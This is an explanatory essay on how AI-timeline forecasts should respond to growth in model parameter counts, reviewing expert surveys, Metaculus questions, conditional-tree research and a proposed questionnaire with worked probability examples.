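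In April 2023, Sam Altman gave a general reason for ignoring parameter counts by comparing the race to increase them to the race for higher processor clock speeds, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Chipmakers once advertised clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, as the main measure of a computer. Eventually they could no longer raise it quickly, but computers kept improving in other ways.

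If the comparison is right, forecasters shouldn't push back their date for AI because models stop growing, or bring it much closer because models grow again. Models shrank in 2024, which supports the claim about models that stop growing. Altman had a reason to play down size, though, because GPT-4 was the first model whose parameter count OpenAI had kept secret. GPT-4 was also reportedly ten times larger than GPT-3, so OpenAI still found extra parameters useful.

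Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, by contrast thinks a fairly small model could hold the core skills of reasoning and look up most of the facts it needs. If so, much of the size of today's models would be memory, and a jump in size would mostly add knowledge. This fits Li's finding that factual recall depends closely on size while reasoning at a given size keeps improving. But it is hard to reason about a subject without knowing a good deal about it, and nobody has shown how small the reasoning core could be.

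Neither argument implies that AI will arrive late. If a small model is enough for AGI, developers may need less compute than forecasters assume and could reach it sooner.

### Why some people still expect scale to be enough

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040. He gave a 30% chance that language models and anything like them would fail, in which case he expected AGI to take much longer. His timeline depends on whether scaling keeps working, and scaling involves much more than adding parameters.

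Patel argues both sides in a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic claims that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, that budget would train a model with about 29 quadrillion parameters on 580 quadrillion tokens. The sceptic objects to the token count, which is about 100,000 times more text than developers had, and making the model larger wouldn't solve that problem.

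The believer answers that GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3 after only a 100-fold increase in scale, and that developers could afford another 10,000-fold increase before spending 1% of world GDP. With the Chinchilla recipe, that would make models about 100 times larger, which is the smaller increase in the 2019 question. The believer also expects models to generate their own training data and learn from the attempts that succeed.

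The disagreement depends mainly on whether reinforcement learning can increase a model's underlying ability. In 2023 the sceptic could say that nobody had shown it does. Reasoning models have since made the believer's position much stronger, although some forecasters still think this training mainly brings out what a model could already do. If they are right, later progress depends more on larger models and more text.

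Another argument for short timelines starts from a model's small size. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* discusses Gato, a single transformer that could perform 604 tasks, from playing games to controlling a robot arm. Its largest version had only 0.21% as many parameters as the model the essay compares it with. The essay's author took this to mean that there was a lot of room to grow.

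So a small parameter count can shorten a timeline as easily as a large one. In the Gato argument, the fewer parameters the model needed to reach a given performance, the better the prospects for a larger model. Kokotajlo imagined a huge model and would have moved his dates only if it performed as well as expected for its size. In both cases the forecaster compares performance with size, so neither could decide whether to move their dates from a parameter count without test results.

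### What the surveys asked

Surveys have collected many more opinions, but on different questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. Each received a random selection of the questions, and some were asked how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected if one input had been scarcer.

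| Input | Imagined change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' effort | half as much | 25% |
| Funding | half as much | 35% |
| Work on training data | half as much | 50% |
| Progress in algorithms | half as much | 50% |
| Cheaper hardware | cost falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

Model size was not among the inputs. It probably affected several of the answers indirectly, because a lab with less money or more expensive chips would have trained smaller models. But two respondents could both have answered 60% for hardware even if one thought size was crucial and the other thought it was irrelevant.

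The answers are also hard to compare with one another. If the cost of hardware falls 5-fold instead of 20-fold, hardware ends up four times as expensive as it would have been, while the other inputs are only halved. This may partly explain why hardware ranked first. The losses can add up to 220% because the inputs overlap, since funding pays for both researchers and chips. AI Impacts acknowledged in the questionnaire that "progress in AI capabilities" was imprecise and told respondents to use whatever meaning came naturally.

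*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey from 2023, which repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers. They again thought that hardware costs mattered most, but this time they thought that researchers' effort and progress in algorithms mattered least. Grace and colleagues took the fairly even spread of answers as evidence against the idea that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. They also found so many answers of exactly 0% and 100% that they suspected some people had misread the questions.

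Even answers without these problems would be about the past decade, so they wouldn't show how a respondent's forecast would change on hearing that models will grow 100-fold. An earlier survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee came closer because it asked about the future, but it also asked about compute rather than model size. Most experts in that survey expected progress to speed up by at least 50% if compute were unlimited.

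The dates in these surveys are more informative than the questions about inputs. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the years by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. That year moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, although the record parameter count for dense models grew 65-fold between 2019 and 2022 alone. Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the published record didn't change, but the forecast moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

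ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys. Researchers could see how well GPT-4 worked, but had only leaks about its size. The surveys didn't establish why forecasts changed, and the second one drew on more conferences and journals, though Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference. Still, the change is fairly good evidence that researchers respond much more to performance than to published size.

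The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a different question in a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. They might still have expected a new method to arrive soon, although the result is sometimes read as a vote for long timelines. "Scaling up" could mean more data, more compute or longer reasoning as well as more parameters. A researcher could agree with the 76% and still move their forecast several years earlier after news of a very large model, if they took it as a sign that investment in AI was growing faster than expected.

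### The judgements side by side

Only Kokotajlo and the reader who questioned him gave a new date for a specified model size. The other rows show the direction of change that each person's argument implies.

| Who | Condition | Direction | Size of shift | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum participant, 2020 | 100 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 | none, as the participant already expected this | small chance of transformative AI at once; median 2030 | larger models are more capable and attract investment |
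| Kokotajlo, before Chinchilla | dense model with 32 trillion parameters by 2023, performing on trend | earlier | median moves to about 2027 | almost human-level text prediction |
| Kokotajlo's questioner | dense models keep growing and perform on trend | earlier | four or five years away | the trend from GPT-3 would continue |
| Kokotajlo's questioner | no rapid growth after GPT-3 | later | no figure | the expected jump hadn't come |
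| Barak, 2022 | 10 to 100 trillion parameters | closer to AGI | no date | scores rise with the logarithm of size, but cost may prevent wide use |
| Altman, 2023 | more parameters | little change | no figure | size is like clock speed |
| Karpathy | more parameters | little change | no figure | much of a model's size is memory |
| Patel, 2023 | scaling keeps working | earlier | 70% chance of AGI by 2040, much later if scaling fails | steady gains so far, with data as the main doubt |
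| *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* | broad abilities in a small model | earlier | no figure | plenty of room to grow |
| Commenter on Nesov's projections, 2026 | growth from 10 to 240 trillion parameters by 2028 | better models | a step like Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5, with no date | about 20 times the effective compute |

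## How to ask for a forecast conditional on model size

A 32-trillion-parameter model could have changed Kokotajlo's forecast dates because of its capabilities, or because it showed how much money and how many chips were available to build it. Anyone who asks for a forecast conditional on model size has to decide which of these effects the answer should include.

### Two meanings of "if models grow 100-fold"

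On the evidential reading, the forecaster imagines learning that the largest models jumped 100-fold in size and infers what else is probably true, such as that someone paid for the chips, the hardware could handle the larger models, and customers presumably wanted them. The forecast is then the ordinary conditional probability P(AGI | jump). On the causal reading, the forecaster imagines someone making the models 100 times larger and changing nothing else. Statisticians often write this probability as P(AGI | do(jump)).

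If you heard that a restaurant had doubled its number of tables, you would guess that business was good. But if you knew that a relative of the owner had left the extra tables there to get rid of them, you would learn nothing about the number of customers.

The 2019 poster's wording mixes the two readings, since "if you found out" suggests the evidential one and "all else is equal" suggests the causal one. A reader who took growth as a sign of investment could answer "much earlier". Another reader with the same beliefs, who took "all else is equal" literally and held compute fixed, could answer "later", because a dense model that large would be trained on too little text. The two would seem to disagree about AI, but their answers would differ only because they understood the question differently.

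A causal question also needs to state what stays fixed because, under the scaling laws, a larger model performs worse with the same compute but better with more compute and text. The AI Impacts questions about halving an input were also causal.

### A worked update

Imagine a forecaster who gives a 40% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. She thinks a 100-fold jump in model size has a 50% chance of happening if AGI arrives by then, and a 25% chance if it doesn't. Out of 1,000 possible futures, her beliefs look like this:

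| | AGI | No AGI | Total | Share with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 200 | 150 | 350 | 57% |
| No jump | 200 | 450 | 650 | 31% |
| All futures | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% |

News of the jump should raise her forecast from 40% to 57%, and news that it didn't happen should lower it to 31%. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, the two numbers average back to where she started:

0.35 × 57.1% + 0.65 × 30.8% = 40%

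A forecaster's forecasts with and without a jump in model size, weighted by the probability of each case, must average to her overall forecast, because every future either contains the jump or doesn't. If she expects that learning whether the jump happened will raise her forecast on average, she should have raised it already.

All of this can hold even if larger models don't cause AGI. Suppose she thinks heavy investment in AI has a 50% chance. With heavy investment, AGI has a 60% chance and the jump 65%. With light investment, the chances are 20% and 5%. At either level of investment, model size makes no difference to the chance of AGI. These beliefs produce the same table. News of the jump still raises her AGI forecast to 57%, because it makes heavy investment 93% likely, but forcing developers to build larger models would leave her forecast at 40%. If she already knew that investment was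 heavy, her forecast would be 60%, and news of the jump wouldn't change it.

The averaging rule also exposes inconsistent answers. Suppose a second respondent gives the same 40% overall, 35% for the jump and 57% if it happens, but stays at 40% if it doesn't because he thinks its absence would be uninformative. His conditional forecasts average to 46%, so at least one of his answers is wrong. If the absence of the jump wouldn't change his forecast, the jump couldn't change it either. A third respondent who says 40% overall, 70% with the jump and 45% without it has made a cruder mistake, because any weighted average of 70% and 45% is at least 45%.

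The same arithmetic limits how much expected news can change a forecast. A forecaster at 40% who was already 90% sure of the jump can't go above 44% when it happens (0.40 / 0.90). A small update may therefore come from someone who thinks size is crucial but expected the growth, so an interviewer should always ask how likely the respondent thought the jump was.

### The 100-trillion-parameter question

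Even a clear numerical threshold can be met in a way that nobody cares about. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026* (Barnett, 2020) is question 3656 on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where 203 forecasters gave it a 90% chance. Metaculus resolved it as "yes" on 28 March 2022, when the largest dense language models of published size had about half a trillion parameters.

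Two systems could have justified that answer, and it isn't clear which did. *Persia* (2021) describes software for training recommender systems, tested partly on production tasks at the video company Kwai, and reports that it can scale to a 100-trillion-parameter model on Google's cloud. The other is BaGuaLu, a framework for training mixtures of experts on a Chinese supercomputer. Its developers presented it at a conference in April 2022.

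In their summary of BaGuaLu, Ma and Zhai write that it can train models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ operations a second and "has the capability to train" models with 174 trillion. According to The Decoder, the team first tested it on a model with 1.93 trillion parameters, which outperformed Google's Switch Transformer. The South China Morning Post, however, reported that the team had trained a 174-trillion-parameter model, the first whose parameter count rivaled the number of synapses in the brain.

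Neither the recommender system nor BaGuaLu provided much evidence about AGI. Most of a recommender system's parameters are in lookup tables, and BaGuaLu's largest configuration mainly showed that a supercomputer could handle a model of that size. A forecaster who expected AGI when networks reached 100 trillion parameters would have had to conclude that it arrived in the spring of 2022.

In January 2023 Metaculus opened a narrower question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), again with a deadline of 2026. The community's forecast stood at 28% with 35 forecasters, and at 15% on another occasion. The question excludes mixtures of experts, but a company with enough chips that wanted publicity could still meet its terms with a badly trained model. Training 100 trillion dense parameters on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3 used, takes 1.8 × 10²⁶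 FLOP, which is close to Nesov's estimate for the largest runs of 2024. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, it would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over five times his projection for 2031.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, found another loophole in the question *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists*. One asked whether merging 1,400 copies of Llama 2 into a mixture of experts and training the result a little longer would count. The reply was yes, if the total reached 100 trillion. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the total would be 98 trillion. Another comment gave the current record as 10 trillion, although Metaculus had already accepted a system at least ten times larger.

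The same ambiguity affects forecasts of parameter count. On a question listed alongside Barnett's, 51 forecasters gave a median of about 1,000 trillion parameters for the largest machine learning model trained before 2030, with a range from 190 to 7,000 trillion. The bottom of that range is just above BaGuaLu's 174 trillion, so the forecasters were probably counting systems like it. Reading the median as a prediction about chatbots would therefore be a serious mistake.

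A better condition includes how much training the model must have had. Metaculus' *If and when this graph is extended to 10^14 parameter models* (2021) specifies 100 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of similar-quality text. The community gave a 30% chance that the learning curve would have slowed down substantially by that point. The question ties size to data and performance, though forecasters may have to wait until 2050 for an answer.

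Conditions based on training compute avoid the problem of idle parameters, but someone still has to measure the compute. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) sets a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027. According to its background text, which cites Epoch AI's estimates, the exact figures are often proprietary. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) depended on an official finding that a model had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The community forecast was 90%, but Metaculus annulled the question, so nobody received a score. Naming a second source in advance is safer, in case the first never publishes an answer.

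### Choosing what to specify

A condition that states growth relative to each reader's expectation, as some of the 2019 conditions did, can still surprise some readers more than others. If two people both expect 100-fold growth, and the condition therefore means 10,000-fold to both, the one who is nearly sure that growth will be between 30-fold and 300-fold will find it almost incredible, while the one who allows for anything from 3-fold to 3,000-fold will be much less shocked.

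Fixed bands of growth in model size work better than a separate threshold for each respondent, provided each respondent also says how likely each band is. The interviewer can then see how surprising each respondent finds each band. Asking about growth so high that the respondent gave it only a one-in-ten chance would equalise the surprise, but everyone would have a different threshold, so their answers couldn't be pooled into a forecast for one event.

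The forecast itself should be a set of probabilities for fixed dates, because medians are hard to check. If a respondent gives median years of 2041 overall, 2034 with the jump and 2046 without it, an interviewer can check only that the first year lies between the other two. For a fixed date, the overall probability must equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of the jump. Probabilities also show which part of the timeline moved, which medians can hide. A fuller alternative is to ask for several percentiles. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th on each input that Hadshar later compared with Cotra's.

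Active parameter counts suit most timeline questions, while total counts suit questions about memory or factual knowledge. The interviewer should name the starting model and use the same kind of count throughout.

Published parameter counts can be checked, but they partly reflect how open developers are. If the leading companies keep their counts secret, published counts can stay flat while those companies' models grow. Estimated counts cover closed models, but the estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of more than six, which is about 40% of a 100-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. For a question that somebody has to resolve, the published count seems the less flawed choice, as long as respondents know that closed models may be larger.

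### Conditional trees

A condition can be precise and still not be worth asking about. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding conditions that would change people's minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used diagrams in which each node is a possible event and each link shows how much that event changes the probability of what follows. Their final outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, but the method would also work for the arrival of AGI.

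Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting short-term questions. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that would change that probability a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a given date, usually 2030, 2050 or 2070. After choosing the best event, the interviewee estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. The interviewer and interviewee then repeated these steps for later dates.

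The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The team used their answers, and rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven experts each answered a random selection of three or six of these questions.

The score for a question depends on how likely the event is and how far it would move the respondent. Write U for the final outcome and c for the event. The value of information is:

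VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

McCaslin and colleagues divide VOI by its largest possible value, the VOI of learning U itself. The result is the average share of the respondent's uncertainty that learning the answer would remove. For the forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance, the 100-fold jump scores only 4.9%, even though she considers the jump twice as likely with AGI as without it.

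The average scores were mostly lower than that:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections or the internet by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| AI passes a long Turing test by 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches graduate students in a broad exam by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
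| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The Turing test and exam questions came from forecasting platforms, and the others came from the interviews. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the superforecasters' average score was nine times higher for interview questions than for popular AI questions from platforms (p = 0.025). For questions that resolve later, it was 11 times higher, but this difference could more easily be chance (p = 0.10). The comparison somewhat favours the interviews because people who write platform questions aren't usually trying to predict extinction.

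Scores for individual questions are much less reliable. One superforecaster's answer accounts for most of the 3.55% at the top of the table. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so the answer implies that half of the extinction risk lies in futures where the event happens. The forecaster may have thought this through, but one unusual answer can greatly affect an average of eight. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between individual questions.

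The last row of the table shows why an interviewer must first settle whether the condition is meant as a cause or as evidence. If there is no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts' probability of extinction rises on average to 1.5 times its original value, and the superforecasters' falls to 0.8 times. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as evidence that there would be no AGI at all, which is a sensible inference. The researchers didn't restrict the links between events and extinction to causal ones or ask interviewees which kind they had in mind, so we can't tell from the scores whether an event would matter in itself.

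### Whether people's conditional forecasts are coherent

McCaslin and colleagues report that even the practised forecasters they surveyed often struggled at first to give coherent conditional forecasts. Some gave a higher probability to the event (c) and extinction (U) together than to extinction alone, which is impossible. The survey software checked that P(U) was greater than P(U|c) × P(c) and asked once for a revision if it was not. The researchers followed up later on answers that were still incoherent. The final answers were therefore more coherent than those people give unprompted.

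The check was also weak, because the survey collected a conditional forecast only for the case where the event happens, and the researchers worked out the other case from it. The respondent who would go to 57% after a jump and stay at 40% without one would pass, because nobody would ask him about the second case.

Comparing the one-minute answers with the 20-minute answers from about two months later shows roughly how stable these judgements are. For events up to 2030, the correlation between a question's two scores was only 0.03. The probabilities of the events correlated at 0.37 and the conditional probabilities at 0.2. In the quick round, every superforecaster gave the question about deep learning revenue a score of zero, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. For events after 2030, the scores correlated at 0.99, but one extreme answer that appeared both times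 probably explains most of that. Some of the instability may reflect better answers in the second round, when people had more time to think.

An interviewer who asks only about a model's inputs can also miss a mismatch between those answers and the forecasters' views on the outcome. Hadshar reports that when she and the Forecasting Research Institute put the tournament superforecasters' answers about hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, it gave a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The same group's median chance of economic growth above 15% by 2100, a rough sign of transformative AI, was 2.75%.

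None of this shows whether conditional forecasts are accurate. McCaslin and colleagues say there is little experimental evidence on how best to collect them, and their own questions don't begin to resolve until about 2030.

The order of the questions might also matter. Their interview script asks for the probability of the final outcome before discussing reasons, then reminds the interviewee of that answer when asking for the conditional forecast. This prevents the discussion from influencing the first answer and makes incoherent forecasts less likely, but it may also keep people too close to their first number. In a follow-up survey, seven superforecasters worked through 16 combinations of events, and two of them raised their overall probability of extinction about fourfold. They may have been reacting to news from the intervening months or to having thought through the scenarios. Randomizing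 the order would help separate these explanations.

### A redesigned questionnaire

The following version keeps the 2019 poster's interest in 100-fold growth over six years. It uses the definition of AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

1. What is the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, and by the end of 2050? This comes before any mention of model size, so that the later questions can't influence it. Two dates are enough to show whether the near or the distant part of a timeline moves, without exhausting the respondent.

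2. By the end of 2032, how many active parameters will the largest language model have, counting only models with published sizes that were trained on at least 10 trillion tokens? Give a probability for each of three bands: under 4 trillion, 4 to 40 trillion, and over 40 trillion. Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, is the starting point, so the boundaries represent roughly 10-fold and 100-fold growth. The minimum number of tokens excludes demonstrations like BaGuaLu's.

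3. Among futures in which the answer falls in each band, what share have AGI by each date? This is the evidential question. Asking about shares of futures discourages respondents from holding everything else fixed, and covering all three bands makes a full coherence check possible.

4. Suppose a donor gives the developer of the largest model just enough chips to make it 100 times larger. The training text and methods stay the same, and the chips can't do anything else. What is the probability of AGI by each date now? This is the causal question, with a list of what is fixed. The scenario is artificial, but a realistic one would bring back the evidence about investment.

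5. What is the probability that a training run exceeds 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2032, according to Epoch AI or, failing that, a panel named in advance? If one does, what is the probability of AGI by each date? What if the largest model also has over 40 trillion active parameters? The threshold is close to Nesov's projection for 2031. If the last two answers are the same, the respondent thinks size adds nothing to what compute already reveals.

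6. Having seen what your answers imply, would you change any of them, and what was your main reason? This gives people a chance to repair inconsistencies, and the reason helps show whether they understood items 3 and 4 as intended.

Half the respondents, chosen at random, should answer item 4 before items 2 and 3. If the two halves' evidential answers clearly differ, the order of the items is affecting them.

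For each respondent, the interviewer multiplies the probability of each band by the share of futures in that band with AGI, then adds the three results. The total should match the answer to item 1. Item 6 shows the respondent any gap, and the interviewer keeps both the original and revised answers. Respondents whose gap is still more than about five points should stay in the data but be reported separately, because excluding them would make the group look more coherent than it is.

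A group's conditional forecast can be calculated by averaging people's conditional answers, but it is better to divide their average probability of the band and AGI together by their average probability of the band. This keeps the result consistent with the group's overall forecast. Suppose one person gives the top band an 80% chance, with AGI in half of those futures, and another gives it a 10% chance, with AGI in 90% of them. The average of their conditional answers is 70%. But the first person puts 40% on the top band and AGI together and the second puts 9%, an average of 24.5%. Dividing that by the average probability of the band, 45%, gives 54%. In their survey of combinations, McCaslin and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the conditions and the conditional answers separately. The group's implied risk of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey. The two revised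 forecasts would account for a rise to only about 0.8%, so the averaging method probably explains some of the rest.

The interviewer can score item 2 and the first part of item 5 at the start of 2033. The Brier score is a simple choice. It is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The interviewer can then ask the same people for a new AGI forecast and compare it with the one they had said they would give. This comparison tests whether people can predict their own updates, and it doesn't require waiting for AGI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar follow-up for their own questions.

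The forecasts for 2036 can also be scored in 2037, but only for the band that occurred. With the numbers from the worked update, if the jump happened and AGI arrived, the conditional forecast of 57% would score 0.18 and the original 40% would score 0.36. If the jump happened and AGI didn't arrive, they would score 0.33 and 0.16. Since everyone is forecasting the same event, a good score could easily be luck, and it would take many such questions to tell who is good at conditional forecasts. Item 4 will never be scored, because nobody will make that donation.
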